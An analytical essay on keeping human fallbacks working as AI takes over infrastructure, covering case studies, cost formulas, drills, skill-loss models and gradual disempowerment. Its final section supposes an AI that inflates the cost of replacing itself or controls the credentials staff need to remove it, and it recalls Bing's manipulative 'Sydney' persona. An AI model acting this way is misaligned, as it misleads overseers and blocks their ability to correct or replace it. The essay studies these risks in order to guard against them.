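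Neither product does the agent's work. If the agent corrupted the insurer's records, a rollback could restore yesterday's files. But if the insurer then switched the agent off, the ten assessors would still have 600 new claims to decide.

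## What the cases share and what keeps a fallback working

An insurer may have the right to switch off its AI but only have ten people to decide 600 claims a day. Many of the real cases have a similar gap between the right to stop and the ability to stop. The table rates them on the five things a working fallback needs. The ratings are rough judgements. Only the three cases marked "AI" involved AI in everyday use.

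| Case | Readable information | Physical controls | Trained staff | Authority | Time | What happened when people needed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk's Tacoma terminal, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unloading continued slowly |
| Exhibition Road, London | Not for blind people | Removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | The council decided to reverse the scheme |
| San Francisco's robotaxis, 2025 (AI) | Yes | Partly | Too few | Company only | Not for ambulances | Cars blocked streets and Waymo suspended its service |
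| Cambrian railway, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A train broke a speed limit before staff took over |
| American radio beacons | Partly | Not in every aircraft | Partly | Yes | Limited | No nationwide test so far |
| Ukraine's local grids, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Crews restored power within six hours |
| Iberian restart, 2025 | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators restored the grid in 12 to 16 hours |
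| Ireland's health service, 2021 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not for every patient | Staff worked on paper and cancelled many services |
| Colonoscopy without AI (AI) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Detection fell in Poland, with no clear fall in Norway |
| Dutch elections, 2006–2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every municipality went back to paper |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, 2026 (AI) | Unknown | Not needed | Probably | Yes | Hours | Customers could switch to other models |
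| Junction for driverless vehicles only | No | Possibly none | Possibly none | Yes | Only once traffic stops | Nobody has built one |

Of the five needs, authority was the one organisations met most often, because somebody could nearly always order a stop or a change. Information was missing more often, and it is hard to supply during a failure. It was the only one of the five that the Cambrian railway lacked.

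These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often fallbacks succeed. Several became well known because something went badly wrong, whereas probably no one would have investigated a bank that ran on paper for an afternoon without trouble.

### What makes a system easier to take back

Ukraine's crews could start work at once because their manual controls still existed, whereas Exhibition Road needed builders. An ordinary upgrade can also remove equipment. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* ("Resilience against IT attacks on hospitals"), describe a May 2022 exercise that simulated a total computer failure at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany. The hospital's building control system ran separately and would have kept working. But the hospital planned to move it onto servers in the main network, where an attack would disable it too.

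The task also has to be slow enough for people to do. Just before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators needed to connect more shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, and had to switch each one manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and there was no time to connect the rest. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the experts want automation to replace such manual steps.

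Keeping a manual step can therefore contribute to a failure. A nuclear-industry standard listed by GlobalSpec sets requirements for deciding whether operators may carry out a safety action or an automatic system must. A utility could use a similar test to decide which of its AI tools need a person as the fallback and which need a simpler machine.

Whether a fallback is enough also depends on whether users can wait or go elsewhere, which is harder when the failure is widespread. Pfenninger and colleagues expect the average department at Ulm to fall to between a quarter and a third of its normal capacity without computers. Suppose a region has ten equal hospitals and one drops to 30%. The other nine could treat the patients it turns away if each did about 8% more work (70 ÷ 9). If the same attack hits all ten, the region can treat only 30% of its usual patients and has nowhere to send the rest.

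A single authority that can order everyone to return together, as the Dutch government did, helps most when nobody gains by returning alone, which is the situation the reversal inequality describes.

Equipment and speed probably matter most, because people can't do the job at all without the equipment or enough time. The other differences mainly affect how much it costs to return to human control and how many users lose service during the switch.

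### Stopping safely, carrying on and going back

People use "fallback" for three aims. The first is to stop safely, in a state where the system endangers nobody. The second is to run at reduced capacity, delivering part of the service while the normal system is unavailable. The third is to return permanently to doing the work without that system.

A junction for driverless vehicles should bring traffic to a safe stop in a power cut. But if the city has removed the signals and nobody has a car they can drive, human drivers can't take over that day, and going back to them permanently would take years of work.

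Some human fallbacks at nuclear plants are meant only to stop the reactor safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers what American operators do by hand outside the control room during a fire, such as opening a valve. These actions succeed if they bring the reactor to a safe shutdown and keep it there, even if the plant stops generating electricity.

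Chemical plants also have safety systems that work without AI and can bring equipment to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges this but questions whether every plant's staff could then run the plant without AI for 72 hours. SecurityWeek describes the goal of CISA's CI Fortify advice as avoiding a complete shutdown, which also requires more than a safe stop.

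A plant could run manually for 72 hours and still have too few staff to do so permanently. Suppose it needs four operators on each shift with AI and eight without, and has cut its staff to five teams of four, or 20 people. With two 12-hour shifts a day, three days without AI require 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 individual shifts. Sixteen people could cover them by working three days in a row, with four in reserve. But the plant's normal rota without AI needs five teams of eight, or 40 people, so a permanent return would mean doubling the staff.

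### The yearly value of a fallback

A fallback is worth keeping if

yearly cost < p × q × (loss without it − loss with it)

Here p is the chance of needing the fallback in a given year, and q is the chance that it works. Suppose p is 5%, and a failure would cost $200 million without the fallback and $40 million with it. If the fallback is certain to work, it is worth up to 0.05 × 1 × $160 million = $8 million a year. If it works only half the time, it is worth up to $4 million a year.

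American courts use a similar calculation, the Learned Hand formula, to judge negligence. Under the formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, applies the formula to human oversight of AI, but notes that the effort of checking an AI's output is hard to define, and that AI systems fail "probabilistically, opaquely, and often at scale". The upkeep calculation also includes q, because a fallback may fail when people need it.

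The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* warns that treating backup power sources as completely reliable while they have fuel, as planners sometimes do, can produce "gross errors", particularly for long blackouts. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* analysed two large sets of operating records and found that a single well-maintained generator has only an 80% chance of supplying power throughout a two-week blackout. Some measures of reliability varied more than tenfold depending on maintenance. Using 80% for q in the example reduces the limit from $8 million to $6.4 million. Few organisations have records this good on how reliably their staff can work without their usual computers.

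The formula also gives the value of an improvement. If drills raised q from 0.5 to 0.8, they would be worth up to 0.05 × 0.3 × 160 = $2.4 million a year. A commenter on *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* asked for similar estimates for different industries. The author had not looked at the question that way but expected the answer to vary a good deal by industry.

Estimating p is harder. Even with a 26% yearly risk of serious failure, a system has about a one in twenty chance of running for ten years without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean ten-year record is therefore consistent with an upkeep limit anywhere from near zero to more than $40 million a year. Few AI models stay in use for ten years, and an old model's record is weak evidence about its replacement. Customers had almost no precedent from which to estimate the probability of the government order that withdrew Fable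 5.

A manager can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating the break-even value of p. A fallback that costs $3 million a year and works half the time is worthwhile if p is above 3 ÷ (0.5 × 160) = 3.75%, or about one failure in 27 years. Judging whether failures are likely to be more frequent than that may be easier than choosing a precise value for p.

The estimate of q should reflect the conditions in which people would need the fallback. A recovery plan that relied on telephones, for example, would have been less likely to work during the cyberattack in Ukraine than in an ordinary test.

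### Why firms spend too little

With p at 5%, a manager who cuts the fallback has an 86% chance of getting through the next three years without needing it (0.95³). The saving appears in every budget, while the failure will probably happen after the manager has moved on. A competitor that cuts its own fallback can also charge less in the meantime.

Firms also leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose the firm in the example would bear only a quarter of the $160 million in losses that its fallback prevents, and customers and neighbours would bear the rest. A fallback that always works would be worth up to $8 million a year to everyone together but only $2 million to the firm. If it cost $5 million a year, the firm would reject it even though society would gain.

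*Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI systems whose continued operation could contribute to a catastrophe. Society as a whole would bear the harm, while developers and their direct customers keep most of the profits from leaving the systems on. The post therefore argues for requiring a plan to take a particular AI offline quickly without significantly damaging the work it does. According to the post, the same problem exists between countries, since each may leave others to bear part of the risk.

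A legal requirement could correct the shortfall but could also be too strict. In the example, forcing the firm to maintain a $12 million fallback would waste at least $4 million a year.

### Keeping people and equipment ready

Regular use is probably the best way to keep a fallback reliable. At Ulm, the blood bank was the most resilient unit because it still worked mainly on paper, and Ireland's paper-based services had the same advantage in 2021. NREL found that backup generators that also do other work while connected to the grid are more reliable than those used only in emergencies, because they run more often. They also have lower net costs, although noise or air-quality rules may prevent a site from running them regularly.

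Organisations that no longer use the old method every day can schedule time without the new one. Google has done this with Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs rely on. If failures have not pushed Chubby below its reliability target in a quarter, engineers take it down deliberately so that other teams find out which of their programs fail without it.

A hospital has to be more careful. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its information system for about 90 minutes from 2 am, while it had 1,936 inpatients and four emergency operations under way. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency program, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average to carry out. This is encouraging evidence that a large hospital can survive a planned outage, but weak evidence about working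 on paper after a daytime attack, because staff had advance notice, the shutdown was at night, and they still had a computer program to use.

Supervising an AI is no substitute for this practice, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues.

A minimum staffing level stops managers from gradually cutting the people a fallback needs. American regulations set a minimum number of licensed operators at nuclear plants, and a plant that wants fewer must request an exemption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* deals with these requests. The commission's fire guidance also excludes the fire brigade from the count of people available to operate equipment by hand, since its members will be fighting the fire. Ulm made a similar allowance by planning to bring in students from its nursing school to help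 with writing and other support work. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how much a legal minimum improves recovery. San Francisco's blackout better shows what can happen when a company staffs for ordinary days.

Old equipment needs maintenance as well as space, as the FAA's worn-out radio beacons show. But some replacements are cheap. Ulm bought computers that work without the network and external storage for moving medical images. It also has about 170 emergency telephones that would keep working if its own network failed, because an outside company runs them.

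Sharing backup generators can help too. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* compares generators that each serve one building with generators that supply a shared local network. In a two-week blackout, the shared network had at least a 93% chance of powering every building, compared with at most 20% for the separate generators. If eight buildings each relied on a single generator with an 80% chance of lasting, all eight would keep their power only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). A network can replace a failed generator's output with spare capacity from another, but every building then depends on the network, which can have its own weaknesses.

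A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. The two may rely on the same cloud service or have contracts that get in the way during an emergency. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, CISA has asked makers of industrial control systems to identify anything that would block isolation or recovery, including contracts and licences. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, adds that a recovery procedure may need a licensing server that is unreachable in the crisis.

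Limiting demand is likely to be the least popular measure. If people could run a port without automation at 60% of its automated capacity, the port could promise only that much to customers who cannot wait and sell the rest with a warning that it might have to cancel. CISA's advice to identify critical customers and set service targets for them is milder because it still lets normal service grow. The evidence for a strict limit comes mostly from calculations, such as those for junctions where traffic has outgrown what traffic lights can handle. A limit also has drawbacks every day, even when nothing fails, so it is easiest to justify where users would be in danger if the service stopped.

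### Testing people before AI takes over

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* wants a plant to treat 72 hours of operation without AI, within agreed error limits, as a requirement it can test. The proposal has five parts:

- The plant writes down when staff must switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice, such as when sensor data are faulty, the equipment is approaching a safety limit, or an operator sees something that conflicts with the AI's recommendations.
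- The operator at the console has permission to do this without waiting for an AI team, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off.
- The plant sets a target for reaching safe manual control, perhaps 30 minutes, and measures how long crews take.
- Everyone knows which displays, alarms and documents remain when the AI is off.
- After a failure, the AI returns as an adviser while people continue to run the plant and compare its advice with their own decisions.

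The post illustrates this with an invented exercise at a distillation column, where staff expect to stabilise the process in 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer. One junior operator has never run the column with the AI off and has only covered it in training slides. The scenario suggests useful things to measure, but it is not evidence of how a real plant would perform. The concern is realistic because AI has already controlled parts of chemical plants, including in a 35-day field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR.

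The nuclear guidance sets a stricter standard of proof. It defines an action as "feasible" if people can complete it in the available time, even if only one attempt in three succeeds. An action is "reliable" only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. Passing one 72-hour test would show that manual operation is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

Showing that a fallback is reliable takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that crews succeed at least 90% of the time, a plant would need about 29 successful drills in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Five crews each drilling every three months could reach that number in about a year and a half, though only short drills could be held that often.

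Demonstrations also tend to be easier than real events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a crew in a demonstration may not have to work in smoke, put on breathing apparatus or deal with a locked door or a stiff valve. If the plant is running, they may only be able to pretend to turn the valve. The guidance therefore calls for extra time. A crew that takes 20 minutes in a demonstration has little margin if the work must be done within 25.

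American nuclear plants have also relied on people too readily. In the early 1990s, problems emerged with a material that many plants used to protect cables from fire. To compensate, some plants planned for operators to work the equipment by hand, without the regulator's approval. In 2002, the regulator told the industry that this broke the rules. A company could misuse an AI fallback in the same way, by promising that staff would take over instead of making the AI safer.

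Testing a fallback before a plant retires its human methods is useful because failures are still cheap to fix. Afterwards, the plant may have to rehire people and buy back equipment. It would also need to repeat the tests with later crews, because the first crews learned the job before the AI arrived and their successors may not have the same skills.

### When drills do harm or become a ritual

Drills can cause accidents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the backup generators took over. The reactor's design was dangerous and the crew had departed from the test plan, but without the test they would have had no reason to put the reactor in the state that led to the accident.

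The upkeep calculation should include the expected harm from drills. In the earlier example, drills that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 were worth $2.4 million a year. If they also carried a 1% yearly chance of causing a $200 million accident, the expected harm would be $2 million a year, leaving $400,000 to cover staff time and lost production. At a 2% chance, the expected harm would be $4 million a year, more than the drills are worth.

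An organisation can make a drill safer by using a simulator, testing one unit at a time or choosing a quiet period, but each of these makes the drill less realistic. Ulm compressed 72 simulated hours into three real ones and did not interrupt care for actual patients. These were reasonable choices, but they meant the exercise could not show how tired staff would become or how much work would pile up. A real outage can also be less clear-cut than a planned one. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour failure at a London intensive care unit that had prepared for losing either its server or the whole network. Staff switched to paper, but they took longer to work out what was wrong because only parts of the network had failed and the hospital had no general plan.

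Drills can also become rituals that produce little besides documents. Ulm's preparations increased the share of units with their own plan for a computer failure from 1.7% to 86.7%. Participants rated the exercise at the equivalent of 85% on average, but their preparedness at only 34%. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that the eight months of preparation had done more for the hospital's resilience than the exercise itself. This is plausible, because the preparation produced paper forms and plans that had not existed before. But the study measured plans and opinions, so it cannot show how much better staff would cope with a real attack.

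Unannounced drills make it harder for staff to behave better than usual because they are being tested. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* describes a trial at community health centres in New York City, in which pretend patients tested how staff screened and isolated people who might be infectious. About 95% of participants found the drills plausible. They attributed good results to clear procedures, training, communication and available equipment, but the trial did not collect the data needed to confirm which of these mattered.

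Switching off a working AI without warning is riskier than sending in a pretend patient. A plant could announce the week of a drill, choose the crew at random on the day, and let the supervisor turn the AI back on if the process approaches a safety limit. If that happens, the plant should record a failed drill without punishing the crew, because staff who fear blame will look for ways to make the next drill easier.

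## Whether a whole society could withdraw from AI

When a chemical plant rehearses a day without AI, its suppliers, its bank and the local hospital are all working normally. A country that withdrew from AI everywhere could not rely on that, and its services would be counting on the same people to do the work AI had done.

Suppose ten services each plan to recruit 400 people who can do the work by hand, and the country has 1,000 such people. Any two services could return to manual work at once, but all ten would need 4,000 people. If each experienced person could train three others in a year, the country would have 4,000 after one year, though nobody would be free to do the work in the meantime. If only 50 experienced people were left, reaching 4,000 at the same rate would take just over three years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that someone who can run a substation can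 also run a hospital laboratory.

The services would compete for the same suppliers of manual controls, and they might all lose their AI on the same day if they used one company's models. The services also depend on one another, since repair crews need fuel, filling stations need card payments, and payments need electricity. If each of the ten services had an independent 90% chance of managing without AI, and none could run without the other nine, the chance of all ten managing would be only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

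A government could avoid much of this by returning services to human control one at a time while AI kept the others running. That would take years, and it would work only if the AI were safe enough to leave running. As in Arthur's model, the first services to return would also be mismatched with partners that still expected a machine's answer within seconds.

### When institutions no longer need people

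A society could also lose control without any system breaking down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small decisions to use AI, each sensible at the time.

1. These institutions serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
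2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does that work, the institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
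5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. If all the institutions drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or change what happens. In the worst case, they could not meet their basic needs.

Most of the argument depends on the second and third steps. A general strike would soon force a government to negotiate if it got 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, but the government could wait for the strike to end if AI companies supplied 95%. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, but automated forces might not. People would therefore lose their means of correcting the change just when they needed them. A tax on AI could keep everyone fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would no longer need the people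 it supported.

The historical evidence for this argument includes "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. This is reasonable evidence of a tendency, but not that the result is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries look after them fairly well, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. The argument is more worrying for a society in which hardly anyone works, but no such society has existed.

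Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter condition for calling the loss permanent. People must have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. People might remain prosperous even then, so good living standards would not show that they were still in control.

### Owners, voters and protesters

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people have some influence over institutions to lose. A critic could object that plenty of governments and companies have served people badly, but Kulveit and colleagues accept in a footnote that institutions do not satisfy people completely and may not be just. How well institutions work still matters, because a society whose institutions already ignore problems would be slower to notice this one.

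An Alignment Forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that people own the machines, so they would still receive income from capital if wages disappeared. Governments could also tax anything that AI systems earn. The post therefore considers it more likely that a few people become very powerful than that all of humanity loses power. Its rough guess is that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, but everyone still loses power, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

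This argument is persuasive about humanity as a whole but less reassuring about withdrawal. If only twenty owners could switch the AI off, and doing so would wipe out their fortunes, everyone else would still have no way to withdraw. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it.

The post also argues that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem, with powerful AI to help them, and that refusing to hand decisions to competent, well-meaning AI could be a grave mistake. Both points are fair, but time helps only if people use it before the alternatives to AI disappear, and a society that hands over decisions for good reasons may still want to be able to take them back.

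People may also fight the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios in which humans gradually lose control include the feedback that speeds up the loss but omit the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and screenwriters have fought for rules on AI through their union. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths, which makes a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that kept its older methods might be able to teach them to others.

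Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The same paper describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of companies and workers who earn their living from AI and defend it. Conflict therefore makes a smooth slide less likely, but it doesn't make a return to human control more certain.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), questioned whether humans losing power to AI would be bad. Groups often lose relative power as societies grow richer, as aristocrats did during the industrial revolution, and few people regret that. However, aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants can still vote. People in a society that could not correct its AI would have no such protection.

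### Electricity is hard to give up too

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process that ends in "irreversible entanglement". Firms that let AI make decisions move faster, so their rivals need AI just to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over, and removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse. The paper compares this dependence to our reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The paper is mainly about national security, and its short passage on entanglement doesn't estimate when it would become irreversible.

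The comparison with electricity can equally support the opposite conclusion. A modern country could not give up electricity without many deaths, and hardly anyone thinks it should be able to. Electricity has made people healthier and richer, and maintaining a second economy that ran on steam and candles would have wasted a great deal of work. If AI does as much good, being unable to give it up may only show how useful it is.

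Society's dependence on electricity suggests that irreversibility need not be harmful in itself. But people who depend on electricity can still replace any part of the system that supplies it. A country can close all its coal-fired power stations over thirty years and change the companies that run the grid, while keeping the power on throughout. Engineers can check the voltage with their own meters. Electricity also has no aims, although the companies that sell it lobby governments.

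A society that needed AI in general but could replace any particular AI would be in much the same position. It would be worse off if the AI in use could influence whether people replaced it or what they replaced it with.

### A model of collapsing skill

*The enrichment paradox* tries to calculate when dependence becomes a trap. Its model follows H, people's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D, the share of tasks they hand to AI:

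dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in skill. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε), and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε lets people with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when the average person (D̄) delegates more. The constants γ and δ set the strength of those two effects.

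A simulation of 100 people gave these results:

| AI's ability (K) | People's eventual skill (H) |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The paper puts its critical threshold, K*, at about 0.85, where skill falls fastest. Better AI therefore leaves people much less able to do without it, which is the paradox in the title.

The K* threshold of 0.85 is specific to the simulation's setup. In the equations, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until K reaches 1, but the simulation adds random variation, which can push people into dependence earlier. Other settings move K* to between about 0.82 and 0.92. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8, and the paper finds that different starting points can lead to different outcomes.

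The paper estimates K for real models by dividing their scores on four tests by human experts' scores. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold applied directly to working life, many professions would have passed it more than three years ago. The disputed evidence on doctors' skills does not show such a collapse. But test scores may overstate what AI can do at work, and the simulation's time steps have no fixed length, so a slow collapse could still be under way.

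### How long recovery would take

If people at zero skill stop using AI, the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). With the simulation's usual values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, their skill, H, rises by only 0.0005 in the first step. Learning then speeds up as skill returns, and solving the equation shows that H reaches 0.5 after about 92 steps.

The paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps in one place and 2,000 in another, and warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The equation does not support that warning. At the usual forgetting rate of 0.03, skill would take about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under complete delegation. If that loss took ten years, regaining half of full skill would take roughly another ten, which is still far too slow for an emergency.

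Irreversibility follows directly from the paper's assumption that learning requires existing skill, although the paper describes it as emerging from the mathematics. In practice, the parameter ε represents teachers, manuals and apprenticeships. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 cuts the recovery time from 92 steps to about 45, which is a good reason to keep some teachers and training courses even after most staff have stopped doing the work by hand.

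In the model, very reliable AI can also leave people more exposed to its failure. At K = 0.9, skill settled at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was absent a quarter of the time, because each absence forced people to practise. Unreliable AI still isn't better, because more work is lost overall. Over 1,000 days, people who could do 13% of the work would lose about 0.87 days of it if the AI was absent for one day. If it was absent for 250 days, they would lose about 164 days of work, even with their greater skill. Scheduled practice can provide the same benefit without unexpected absences.

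A two-skill version of the model is more relevant to a whole society. In this version, people who delegate one skill to AI can spend the time they save improving the other, so they may be better off overall. But once AI is good at both skills, people's ability in each collapses.

The available data don't show whether any of this would happen. The paper takes its forgetting rates from earlier studies of students, the Polish colonoscopies, people navigating by GPS, and airline pilots. It calculated each rate from the single decline reported in each study, so a good match was guaranteed. The broader test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fit the 102 scores closely with only three parameters. But the average score across developed countries fell only from 500 to 472, partly during the pandemic, and no country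 gave up the internet. The scores therefore provide no test of either a sudden collapse or a recovery.

### A threshold that nobody has measured

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions. Beyond it, rebuilding human capacity would take so much money for so long that an institution would always find it more sensible to keep using AI. The institution might still be formally able to reverse course, but it would never budget for doing so.

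Sahoo's baseline simulation reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss it takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. These dates depend on numbers Sahoo chose. In the baseline, an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own capacity loses 17% of what remains each year. It would fall to half its original capacity in under four years (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47) and to a tenth in just over twelve, so the date depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The equation also has no term that lets capacity grow, so recovery is impossible in the model.

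The paper's historical check does not help, because it concerns American federal spending on preventing crises, not AI, and its figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that $150 billion was 86% of federal spending in 2007, which would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but the actual budget was in the trillions.

The concept is still useful, and Sahoo leaves the threshold's value open. Researchers could begin to measure it by retraining groups that had relied on AI for two, five and ten years to the same standard and comparing the costs. A sudden jump in cost would suggest a threshold, while a steady rise would suggest that delay makes a return more expensive but never impossible.

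### AI as a teacher and as a backup

AI could also make withdrawal easier by writing manuals for systems that nobody fully understands any more, or by simulating faults for trainees. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI output that people can understand and using AI delegates to represent people's interests. In the student study that *The enrichment paradox* uses, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower without it, while those whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. How people use AI may therefore matter as much as how often they use it.

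People would need to do this work while they still had an AI they trusted. They would also have to test the manuals with the AI off, because if the AI was wrong about how a system works, the manuals could repeat the mistake.

A society could also keep a second AI as a fallback. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail for the same reasons. A second AI can provide some of that protection, and other models were available to take over during the June 2026 withdrawal.

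As with the signallers' check on the Cambrian railway, a shared fault would undo much of this protection. If each AI fails 1% of the time and a fifth of the failures have a cause that affects both, both are down about one time in 500, instead of one in 10,000 if they failed independently. The two AIs could rely on the same data centre or type of chip, be vulnerable to the same method of attack, or be subject to the same government order.

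AI models can also share flaws because they learn from the same text. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, and their writing became training material for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows that buying from two companies does not guarantee two independent systems.

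A second AI would fail along with the first if both had learned the same mistake, or if the second judged the first using only information the first supplied. If people wanted to withdraw because AI in general had too much influence, replacing one AI with another would not reduce that influence.

### When dependence becomes loss of control

A society can rely on AI without losing control to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI models in practice, holds that deferring to AI is not necessarily a problem, but becomes one if, for example, it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control for humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that definition, a city could depend on AI to run its trams for ever and remain in control,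 as long as it could still change the routes, the priorities and the supplier.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this problem mathematically for one person with an AI adviser. It compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect to achieve later, as the adviser's influence grows. Under the model's assumptions, the person can secure less and less independently of the advice, even if their goals never change. For a society, the equivalent question is what people could still get done if the AI gave bad advice or did not cooperate.

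The clearest sign of trouble would be an AI that could resist or shape the decision to replace it. Suppose replacing the AI that plans a government's power grid would bring $10 billion in benefits and cost $8 billion. If officials ask the AI for an estimate and it gives $12 billion, they will keep the system without breaking any rule. The overestimate need not be deliberate, since the developer would lose a contract and may have trained the AI on optimistic accounts of its own products. The AI could resist more directly if it also controlled the accounts and passwords that staff needed to remove it.

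People who profit from the system could also block a decision to withdraw, as the owners of Britain's small coal wagons helped to keep those wagons in use. Voters can sometimes overcome this ordinary kind of political opposition, but it is much harder if they and their representatives get nearly all their information about the system from the system itself.

A government can test its AI's estimate of what replacing it would cost while the AI is still easy to replace. It could have engineers who do not use the system make their own estimate, then replace the AI in one region and compare the actual cost with both estimates.
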